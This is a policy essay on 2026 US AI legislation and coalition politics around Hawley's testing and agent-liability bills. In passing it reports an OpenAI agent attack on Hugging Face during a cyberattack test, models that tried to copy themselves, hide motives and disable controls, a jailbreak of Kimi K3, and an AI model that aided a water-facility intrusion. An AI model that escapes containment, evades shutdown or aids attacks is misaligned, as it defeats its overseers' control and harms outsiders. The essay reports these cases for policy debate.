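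The accord still had some practical effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December a White House task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. These auditors could find problems that a company had missed or preferred not to look for. But they would be less independent than the Energy Department's testers would be under the testing bill, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

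The accord also made it easier for Republicans to avoid a vote. A senator worried about rogue agents could now say that the president was dealing with them, and wait to see whether the companies kept their word.

### Hawley's hearing on rogue agents

The next day, Hawley held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". It focused partly on the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Hawley held it as chairman of a Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The subcommittee could not advance the testing bill. Hawley had invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

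**Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri)** said he was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by agents (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). He called agents products and said their makers should be responsible if one crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. He was angriest that AI companies were lobbying for an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let them collude further.

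Hawley's hostility to Big Tech may conflict with the fear of catastrophe on the question of an antitrust exemption. Competitors that agree to delay a dangerous model could be breaking antitrust law, and an exemption is one way to let them slow down together. It could also help them keep out smaller rivals, so Hawley had good reason to be suspicious. Congress could limit an exemption to safety agreements that the government supervises, but Hawley rejected any exemption.

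**Rick Scott (Republican, Florida)** said repeatedly that "the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. He is as hostile to Beijing as Hawley, but he took that hostility as a reason to race China in AI.

**Joni Ernst (Republican, Iowa)** made much the same argument. She praised AI's uses in law enforcement and the military and acknowledged the fears they raised, but she did not want the United States to fall behind China. Her argument and Scott's are both compatible with testing, since a short test need not end the country's lead. But both senators started from the burden of regulation, and Hawley would have to persuade them that his bill would add little to it.

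**Ashley Moody (Republican, Florida)** talked about fraud and harm to children, and asked the witnesses how Congress could improve transparency, information sharing and incident reporting. She seemed more open to new rules than Scott or Ernst. The testing bill doesn't require companies to report incidents, so she might be interested in an amendment that does.

**Andy Kim (New Jersey)**, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said there was a growing understanding that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments, which might turn out to be "empty declarations". He was responding directly to the previous day's accord.

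**Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut)** urged support for the testing bill. Hawley had endorsed it two weeks earlier, but he used his own hearing mainly to promote a new bill on liability.

**Ruben Gallego (Democrat, Arizona)** worried that AI systems could develop languages that people cannot understand. According to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, he also pointed out that companies have no duty to report rogue models and that no universal "kill switch" exists.

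Some of the witnesses' proposals would fill gaps in the testing bill. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, wanted qualified outside researchers to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. They could then find a dangerous model that the developer used only internally and that the Energy Department might never learn about. Chris Painter, president of METR, asked for more public disclosure about what frontier models can do and what has gone wrong, whereas much of the testing under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would be classified.

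Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, gave an example that didn't involve a rogue agent. An AI model had guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility, where the attacker tried to log in more than 2,800 times. Testing could also show officials which models make such attacks easier.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest and now runs the AI Futures Project, responded to the argument about China by suggesting that developers be required to devote less of their resources to using AI to improve AI. He argued that this would slow China's progress as well as the American frontier. This is probably because Chinese developers learn from American models, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. Slowing both countries would not be enough for Scott or Ernst, who want the United States to stay ahead. The American lead would still shrink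 if American companies slowed down more than Chinese ones.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley's new bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make companies and users liable when their agents hack into computers. His partner was Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and 葉 described three main provisions:

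- An operator, meaning whoever puts an agent to work, would face criminal and civil liability for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would face the same liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had not taken reasonable precautions to prevent it.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

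Murphy wanted executives to face possible prison time. The provision on developers is the more demanding one, because "should have known" covers carelessness as well as deliberate wrongdoing. Criminal laws usually require more than carelessness for a prison sentence.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained at the hearing why existing law might not be enough. Hacking laws often require prosecutors to prove intent, a standard Congress wrote for human offenders. If no person intended a break-in, it is hard to say who committed the crime. Trump was therefore too confident when he wrote that the government already had tremendous criminal power over the companies. Ohm did think other laws could help, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair and deceptive business practices and victims can sue under ordinary state law.

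Ohm went further than Hawley in one respect, recommending strict liability for serious injuries and deaths connected to an AI cyberattack. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Hawley's bill would instead let a careful developer defend itself by pointing to its safeguards.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how the developer provision might work. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, and Semafor reported that the attack happened during a test of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company could hardly argue that it did not know its agents might hack. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI's isolated test environment had been a reasonable precaution, even though it failed. Prosecutors could not use the new law against OpenAI for that attack, because the Constitution forbids applying a criminal law to acts committed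 before it passed.

Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, so its developer might not be able to take any precaution that lasts. 葉 noted that the British security company Mindgard got Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about terrorism and biological weapons. American prosecutors could do little to a Beijing company, but they could charge an American developer that released a similar model. A strict reading of the bill might therefore discourage American open-weight models and leave the market to Chinese ones, which neither Hawley nor Scott would want.

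Testing is meant to find a dangerous ability before an agent causes harm. Criminal and civil liability apply afterwards, though the prospect of a case may make a company more careful. Liability suits Hawley's view of AI companies as careless manufacturers, but it is much less useful against extinction because no one would survive to bring a case.

It is unclear whether Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had. LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to do so, and Hawley's press release, reposted by Targeted News Service, also uses the word "announced". Senators often publicize a bill before they file it, so Graham's wording may have been imprecise. Besides Hawley, Murphy is the only senator known to have put his name to the bill.

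### The proposals at the end of 2026

The Republican leaders' draft would give the government more power than the testing bill would. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan attributed these terms to a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks.

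Cruz's involvement is surprising because he had led the campaign for the moratorium. He probably got involved because the draft would also override state AI laws. He described the catastrophic risks he had in mind as biological and nuclear, a much narrower set than the testing bill's list of adverse incidents. He might accept a federal power over a few extremely dangerous models in exchange for removing many state laws.

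The negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, did not take part in the talks. She opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. If this was the Thune–Klobuchar bill, the estimate was too optimistic, as that bill was not among the three serious frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues counted on 4 December.

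In late September, Republicans Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma joined Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware and Brian Schatz of Hawaii on a milder bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Britt and Lankford had also joined Hawley's bill on chatbots and children. Their support for both bills is the best evidence that Republicans who start with child safety may go on to support wider rules for AI companies, though disclosure demands much less than a federal test.

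Members of the House were working on stronger measures. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order shutdowns. Semafor pointed out that a switch might not be enough, because models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable such controls.

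Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, having published a draft with Lori Trahan in June. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks. Like the draft, it would preempt state laws for three years.

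Trahan later released a revised version that would let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan said they were still talking. The most obvious explanation is that Trahan removed the preemption he wanted, but the power to block models could also have deterred him.

The other two proposals are the MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff of California, and the SAFE AI Act, from the Democratic representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and the Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government stop a dangerous model.

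| Proposal | Main federal power | State laws | Known Republican backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing bill | Compulsory participation in federal testing; no approval | Remain | Hawley and one cosponsor |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Federal law would override them | Thune and Cruz, as negotiators |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments | Three-year preemption of laws on AI development | At least two: Obernolte and Franklin |
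| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluation and power to block models, but no binding safety standards | Stronger laws remain | None |
| MONITOR Act | Licence before release | Stronger laws remain | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; power to block models | Stronger laws remain | One: Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act is therefore both the strictest of the three new bills and the only one with a Republican backer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy as saying that developers should "show they've done their homework" before wide release. She also praised the outline for leaving room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Utah already has its own AI law. Maloy's reasons resemble those of the Republican governors who opposed the moratorium,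 and the announcement doesn't mention China.

The three published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Under the draft, government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally and before release, which would close the largest gap in the testing bill. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders, an idea close to Hawley's. The government could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that officials could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

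Johnson, Scott and Ernst would find the limits on the speed of progress hardest to accept. The act's timetable may also disappoint people who fear catastrophe. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The draft may change before anyone introduces it as a bill, since Beyer was still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments in November.

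### The defence bill as a route for chip controls

Senators who want to limit chip exports have an easier path than Hawley has for testing, because they can add their measures to the annual defence bill, which passes every year. Keeping chips from a rival's armed forces fits easily into such a bill. In October 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, which would have made companies offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Negotiators removed it from the final bill that December, after Nvidia and the White House opposed it, but chip controls had at least passed one chamber, while the testing bill had not reached a committee vote. Testing could be tied to the defence bill through the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work, but Hawley and Blumenthal have found no comparable way to add it.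 Chip controls also make it easier to combine hostility to China with hostility to Big Tech. In December 2026, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings in both chambers over chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Testing divides the China hawks because it would mainly burden American developers.

### What the election changes

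Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. Cruz will then lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell is in line to replace him. She wants strong federal standards and independent testing, so the committee, which took no action on the testing bill for over a year, may become one of the most receptive to such legislation.

The Judiciary Committee, which has the decoupling bill, will also get a Democratic chair, though not Richard Durbin, who did not run for re-election. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship, probably to Kim, and will no longer be able to call a hearing like the one in September. In the House, Johnson will no longer decide which bills reach the floor. According to Solender, Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the chamber, and they can now create one.

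Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce the testing bill, since it lapses with the old Congress. Democratic chairs would be free to start instead with the MONITOR Act or something like the SAFE AI Act, both of which go further than the testing bill and neither of which Hawley has sponsored. His vote would still matter, because Democrats will need six Republicans to end debate on a bill, down from 13.

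That is achievable, but it is not obvious who the six would be. Hawley, Britt, Lankford, Thune and Cruz each backed or helped negotiate a new federal duty for AI companies in 2026, but on different measures. Thune and Cruz were working on a draft that would override state laws. Hawley fought such an override in 2025, and Cantwell would accept one only in return for strong federal rules. Thune will also no longer control the Senate's schedule.

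The election has made it much easier to get a testing bill to the president's desk, but not to enact one over his veto. To override him, Democrats would need 13 Republican senators willing to oppose him openly, as well as a two-thirds majority in the House.

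## Whether the three motives can hold a coalition together

Hawley will need at least six Republican votes to pass a testing law in the next Congress, even if every Democrat joins him. He could look for them among China hawks, critics of Big Tech and the few Republicans who fear a catastrophe. Political scientists disagree about how long an alliance lasts when its members support a measure for different reasons.

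### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle joined the federal government in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and was surprised to find that companies did not always want to get rid of costly rules, because a rule can also protect a company from its competitors. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he illustrated this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers support them because they can sell more illegal liquor when legal sellers are closed. The two groups can support the same law without agreeing about drink or ever meeting.

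Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "crude" but was more confident than before that mixed motives help a law survive. He wrote that durable social regulation has to be "demanded by both of two distinctly different groups" (quoted in Rick Reviews Books' *Economist Adam Smith Describes How 'Bootleggers & Baptists' Cooperate* (2014)).

The testing bill could attract both moral and self-interested supporters. Around three dozen church leaders signed the May 2026 letter on vetting AI models, and they make a moral case much as the Baptists did. The bootleggers would be large AI companies that can afford testing more easily than their rivals. But for now the bill's threshold mostly burdens the largest companies, so they would gain little from it. If hundreds of models cross the threshold by 2030, as Epoch AI projects, smaller rivals would have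 to pay for testing too, and the large companies might start to defend the law, though too late to help pass it.

Yandle's theory fits Hawley's wider combination of aims less well. In the theory, bootleggers and Baptists want the same law, while China hawks and people who fear catastrophe mostly want different laws and have reasons to dislike each other's. Removing the moratorium was a single measure that people with several motives could support, but the decoupling and testing bills are two measures with mostly different supporters.

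Yandle also listed developments that can break up an established arrangement, including new technology, new information and changes in the committees that oversee regulators. Sunday closing laws lasted for generations partly because the liquor trade changed slowly. AI changes within months, and control of the committees will change in January.

### Shared beliefs and convenience

The political scientist Paul Sabatier thought that lasting alliances depend on shared beliefs. In *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process* (1991), he described "advocacy coalitions" of officials, lobbyists, researchers and others who work together for years to turn their beliefs into policy. He distinguished core beliefs, such as how far government should intervene in markets, from secondary ones, such as which policy instrument is best. People rarely give up core beliefs, so he expected coalitions built on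 them to keep much the same members for a decade or more.

Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025), in *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, contrast these alliances with "coalitions of convenience", whose members have different beliefs and goals. They consider such coalitions "likely to be short-lived", but they did not test how long any coalition lasted. They studied who worked with whom on climate policy in nine countries and found that organizations stuck more closely to like-minded partners where institutions favour majority rule over broad agreement. The United States is hard to place on this scale because it combines a two-party system with strong federalism.

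The regulation of car exhaust offers better evidence on how long coalitions last. In *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process*, Zafonte and Sabatier (2004) analysed 26 years of testimony by organizations. The coalitions stayed fairly stable through the oil embargo of 1973–74 and the 1980 elections, but they found little support for the theory's claim that broad beliefs are more stable than narrow ones. A narrow shared aim, such as testing frontier AI, might therefore hold people together about as well as a shared philosophy.

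Both of Sabatier's examples of core beliefs divide Hawley's possible allies. One is the proper scope of government. Hawley, Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders all want the government to control AI companies, while Rick Scott and Joni Ernst began with the burden of regulation at the September hearing. The other is how to share power between levels of government. The Republican governors who fought the moratorium did so to protect state laws, but a federal testing programme would give Washington a larger role. By Sabatier's standard, Hawley fits better in a coalition with Democrats than with the other China hawks.

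Sabatier acknowledged a complaint that his theory neglected interests. *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Policy & Politics blog, 2026) describes how two researchers, Pechmann and Hinkel, tried to correct this by treating the pursuit of short-term benefits for oneself or one's group as a "material belief", alongside beliefs about what is good for society. A Republican senator who believes in testing may still vote against it to keep Trump's endorsement or a donor's money.

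### Why vote trading can unravel

People who want different laws can still trade votes. Riker and Brams (1973) showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that a trade can benefit the traders while harming everyone else, and that if enough legislators trade, all of them can end up worse off. For example, if each pair among three senators makes a deal worth +1 to both partners and −3 to the senator left out, each senator gains 2 and loses 3, for a net loss of 1.

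Riker and Brams also found that trading may never settle into a stable result. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, proved that the preferences that make vote trading possible are the same ones that produce cyclical majorities, in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Whatever deal legislators reach, someone can therefore offer some of them a better one, as Ted Cruz tried to do with Marsha Blackburn during the moratorium fight.

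A more recent result is more favorable to vote trading. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, proved that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable outcome, whatever the number of voters or proposals. If any group of voters may trade, that outcome also can't be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off. But their model treats votes as physical ballots that people hand over, with "no enforcement or credibility problem", whereas a senator can only promise a future vote and can break that promise.

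### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They show how much each bill is worth to each group compared with passing neither. Each group votes for whatever benefits it, and a bill passes only if all three groups vote for it.

| Group | Decoupling | Testing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| China hawks | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Critics of Big Tech | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Those who fear catastrophe | −1 | +3 | +2 |

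Neither the decoupling bill nor the testing bill can pass alone. The people who fear an AI catastrophe would vote against decoupling, and the China hawks would vote against testing. If the sponsors combine the bills, every group gains and the package passes.

The hawks gain least from the package, so they are the first to leave when something changes. If they came to value testing's effect on the race with China at −4 instead of −2, the package would be worth 3 − 4 = −1 to them, and they would vote against it. Another Chinese model as surprising as DeepSeek's R1 might be enough to change their minds.

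The order of the votes also matters. If Congress passes decoupling first, the hawks already have their +3, and voting for testing would reduce it to +1, so they have no reason to keep their promise unless they need the other groups again. Those who fear catastrophe would then be left with −1, which is worse than never making the deal. They should therefore refuse to vote for decoupling first, and the hawks should refuse to pass testing first, because the other side could abandon them too.

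The hawks might also get part of what they want outside the package. If the annual defence bill included chip controls that gave them 2 of the 3 points they expected from decoupling, the rest of decoupling would be worth only +1 to them, and the package would be worth 1 − 2 = −1. The chip controls would then end the deal on testing, even though the other groups might welcome them.

Critics of Big Tech gain if either bill passes. That may be why a senator who shares their hostility introduced both, but his support is poor evidence that the other groups would gain too.

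Putting both measures in one bill solves the problem of which comes first only until the bill becomes law. The testing programme would need money from Congress and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawks who already had their bans could then oppose both the funding and the renewal.

The example is stricter than the real Senate in one respect. With Democrats supplying most of the votes for testing, the sponsors would need only a few hawks who value testing more than their colleagues do, not the whole group.

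### The case for stability

Supporters of the coalition can first point to a common opponent, the technology companies. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) argues that Trump's order against state AI laws serves economic elites at the expense of populist consumer protections. That gives the populist right a lasting reason to oppose the companies, one it shares with the left. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, candidates from both parties had already won local votes by campaigning against AI or for limits on its growth. The article compares the AI industry's political fund, Leading the Future, with a similar fund for cryptocurrency, which met much less popular anger because few Americans own cryptocurrency or feel strongly about it.

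The companies are a common opponent, but they can also win over parts of the coalition one at a time. If they accept age checks on chatbots and pay for their own electricity, they will have addressed the concerns of many parents and rural voters without any testing of frontier models. Trump has begun to make such offers. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that by March 2026 he was embracing some regulation in a populist tone, with gestures towards child safety and electricity prices. China hawks also have a different opponent, China. They dislike Nvidia when it sells chips there, but many of them want OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead of Chinese developers.

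A shared belief that AI is too dangerous to leave to companies would be a firmer basis. On the religious right, this belief can go deeper than anger at an industry. Brendan Steinhauser told Woolf that evangelical scepticism comes from the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Someone who believes this will not change their mind because a company improves its child safety settings. Sabatier expected convictions of this kind to last for decades.

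Religious belief does not lead everyone to the same policy. A group of Christian ministers urged caution in a May 2025 letter to the White House, but also wrote that they "do not want to see the AI revolution slowing". People also mean different things by "dangerous". The testing bill's definition of an incident covers job losses, foreign weapons and loss of control, so its supporters can all call AI dangerous and still disagree about what officials should test first. Bannon and Sanders also disagree about whether the president or Congress should take charge.

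The best argument that the coalition would be stable is that testing also serves national security. Hawks would then have their own reason to support testing and wouldn't need anything in return. If testing were worth +1 to them in the invented example, it would pass without decoupling. Tests could show the government what Chinese models will soon be able to do, and Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael already wanted tighter control of advanced models, partly because of China.

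But hawks can get much of this benefit from the voluntary reviews under Trump's June order, so the sponsors have to convince them that voluntary access will fail. The attack on Hugging Face supports that argument. Hawks may also worry about the theft of model weights, so requiring officials to test models at the companies would help the coalition more than further speeches about China.

Finally, decoupling might reduce the pressure to race, which is why Bannon wants to cut China off before regulating at home. In that order, the two bills would be steps in one plan, so hawks would still have a reason to support testing after decoupling had passed.

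Decoupling would work slowly, if at all, and American companies would go on racing each other. It would also weaken Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that an American slowdown slows China too, because that effect probably depends on Chinese developers learning from American models. Decoupling could give the United States a longer lead for a few years, but it would leave China with a programme that American restraint could not influence.

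### The case against stability

The race with China is the main reason to expect the coalition to break up. Scott, Ernst, Trump and Mike Johnson have all cited it to argue against AI rules.

Testing would shorten the lead over China less than the race argument implies. A fixed 30-day delay would cut a six-month lead to about five months, and the loss would not grow with each new model, since a company can train the next one while officials test the last. But the testing bill sets no deadline, so a hawk can reply that nobody knows how long the delay would be. Adding a deadline would weaken the race argument considerably, but it would not persuade those who object to any federal power over AI companies and mention China because it is their most popular argument.

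The decoupling bill bans joint research with no exception for safety work, which could also drive people who fear catastrophe out of the coalition. Many of them want an agreement with China, which would require technical experts in both countries who can check whether the other is complying. The invented example may therefore understate how much decoupling would hurt them. If decoupling were worth −4 to them, they would leave the package just as the hawks did.

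Hawley could largely fix this by exempting research on testing and controlling AI. But hawks would ask which research counts as safety research, because a method that makes a model follow its operators' instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Exempting an approved list of topics might satisfy both groups. Neither has had to settle the details, because the decoupling bill never came up for a vote.

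Loyalty to Trump is another factor. Joe Allen, the *War Room* writer, told Woolf that people look to politicians to learn "how they should think and what they should do". He worried that Trump was presenting the technology companies as the good guys, and named Blackburn and Marjorie Taylor Greene among the politicians sending the opposite message. Greene has since left Congress and Blackburn is about to leave the Senate, so Republican voters will hear less of that message from Washington.

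The record on loyalty to Trump is mixed. Hawley, Bannon and several others opposed preemption in November 2025 although Trump wanted it, so some populists will defy him over AI. But Humans First welcomed an order that gave it neither compulsory testing nor government approval of models. Loyalty could also help the coalition. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against sexual deepfakes, passed with wide support from both parties after Melania Trump endorsed it. If Trump changed his mind about testing, Hawley might find his six votes within a week. But senators who joined because Trump asked them to could leave if he changed his mind again, and his term ends in January 2029.

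### The debate among safety advocates

People who work on catastrophic AI risk have disagreed about whether to ally with the populist right. In January 2026 about 90 political and community leaders, including progressive organizers, Trump supporters and safety advocates, met at a hotel in New Orleans. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays a report in The Verge, says the attendees did not know who else was coming until they arrived. The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

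Supporters of an alliance argue first that it would give safety researchers political power. The researchers have expertise but few votes, while the populist right has an audience of millions and some access to the president. Geoffrey Miller told sceptical colleagues that they could best oppose the accelerationists around Trump through conservatives who already favoured a pause, regulation or treaties. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, he described three days of conversations that helped him learn which arguments work with nationalists and Christians. He also suspected that many advocates had never approached the right because they assumed its supporters were too stupid to understand the subject.

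Allies don't have to agree about everything. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone has little reason to care whether a senator opposes it out of concern for truckers or children, or for religious reasons. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a 2026 post addressed to safety advocates, says, "Ideological discomfort is essential for a broad coalition." If advocates worked only with the left, AI safety might also become a partisan cause that half of Congress would oppose on principle.

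Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that everyday concerns may get extinction risk onto the agenda, though many advocates used to fear they would push it out of legislation. Alex McCoy, who led the left-wing side of Humans First, told the publication that people naturally talk about what they feel now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet."

Opponents doubt that the alliance would last long enough to be worth forming. Some of the populists' complaints, such as that chatbots favour the left, have nothing to do with safety. A company could settle that complaint by releasing a chatbot with conservative opinions, which would be no easier to control. Critics of Miller's talk also argued that the movement is more loyal to Trump than to any principle, so the alliance could lose most of these members if he changed his position. One critic trusted religious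 organizations more, because they would defend human dignity whoever was president.

Opponents also point out that nationalists are unlikely to support international control of the computing power used to train AI, which many safety advocates consider essential. They think the populist right can supply a few decisive votes in a single campaign, as it did against the moratorium, but cannot be a long-term partner. Some advocates also object on moral grounds, because they think Trump's movement is damaging the rule of law and don't want to help it gain respectability.

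Both sides can accept cooperation on a single vote, but they disagree about what advocates should give in return. Advocates risked little by fighting the moratorium alongside Bannon, because they gave up none of their own aims and he could not have restored the moratorium alone if he had left the next day. Supporting decoupling in exchange for later votes on testing would be much riskier, because advocates would have to act first and rely on a promise. It makes sense for them to work with populists on measures both groups already want and to refuse deals that require trust. The alliance is as fragile as its critics say, which is a reason for advocates to limit what they offer, but it does not refute Miller's case for talking to conservatives.

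Even without a deal, chatbot legislation could still crowd out testing, since the GUARD Act is the only one of Hawley's AI bills known to have left committee. If McCoy is right, senators who began with chatbots are likely to move on to frontier models. Katie Britt and James Lankford took a step in that direction with their disclosure bill, but neither has cosponsored the testing bill.

### The cases compared

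The table compares the main attempts to block or pass measures. Its last column mixes votes, cosponsors and signatures, which involve very different levels of commitment. Even so, appealing to more motives has not brought in more Republicans. The testing bill appeals to all three motives, but the GUARD Act, which relies mainly on concern for children, attracted more Republican cosponsors, perhaps partly because Hawley recruited harder for it.

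| Case | Motives active among supporters | Aim | Republicans who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling bill, January 2025 | Hostility to China, some hostility to Big Tech | Enact | Hawley alone |
| Removal of the moratorium, July 2025 | Hostility to Big Tech; fear of catastrophe among campaigners | Block | 52 senators in the final vote, but only four to eight with a position of their own; 17 governors |
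| Testing bill, September 2025 | All three in the text | Enact | Hawley and one cosponsor |
| GAIN AI Act on chip sales, October 2025 | Hostility to China and Big Tech | Enact | Jim Banks as sponsor; passed the Senate inside the defence bill, then removed |
| GUARD Act, October 2025 | Hostility to Big Tech, mainly over children | Enact | Hawley and six cosponsors |
| Preemption in the defence bill, November 2025 | Hostility to Big Tech | Block | At least two senators and one governor |
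| Letter on vetting models, May 2026 | Hostility to Big Tech, some fear of catastrophe | Enact, by executive order | More than 60 Trump allies |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, September 2026 | Hostility to Big Tech, fear of rogue agents | Enact | Hawley alone |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Fear of catastrophe, distrust of companies | Enact | One representative, Celeste Maloy |
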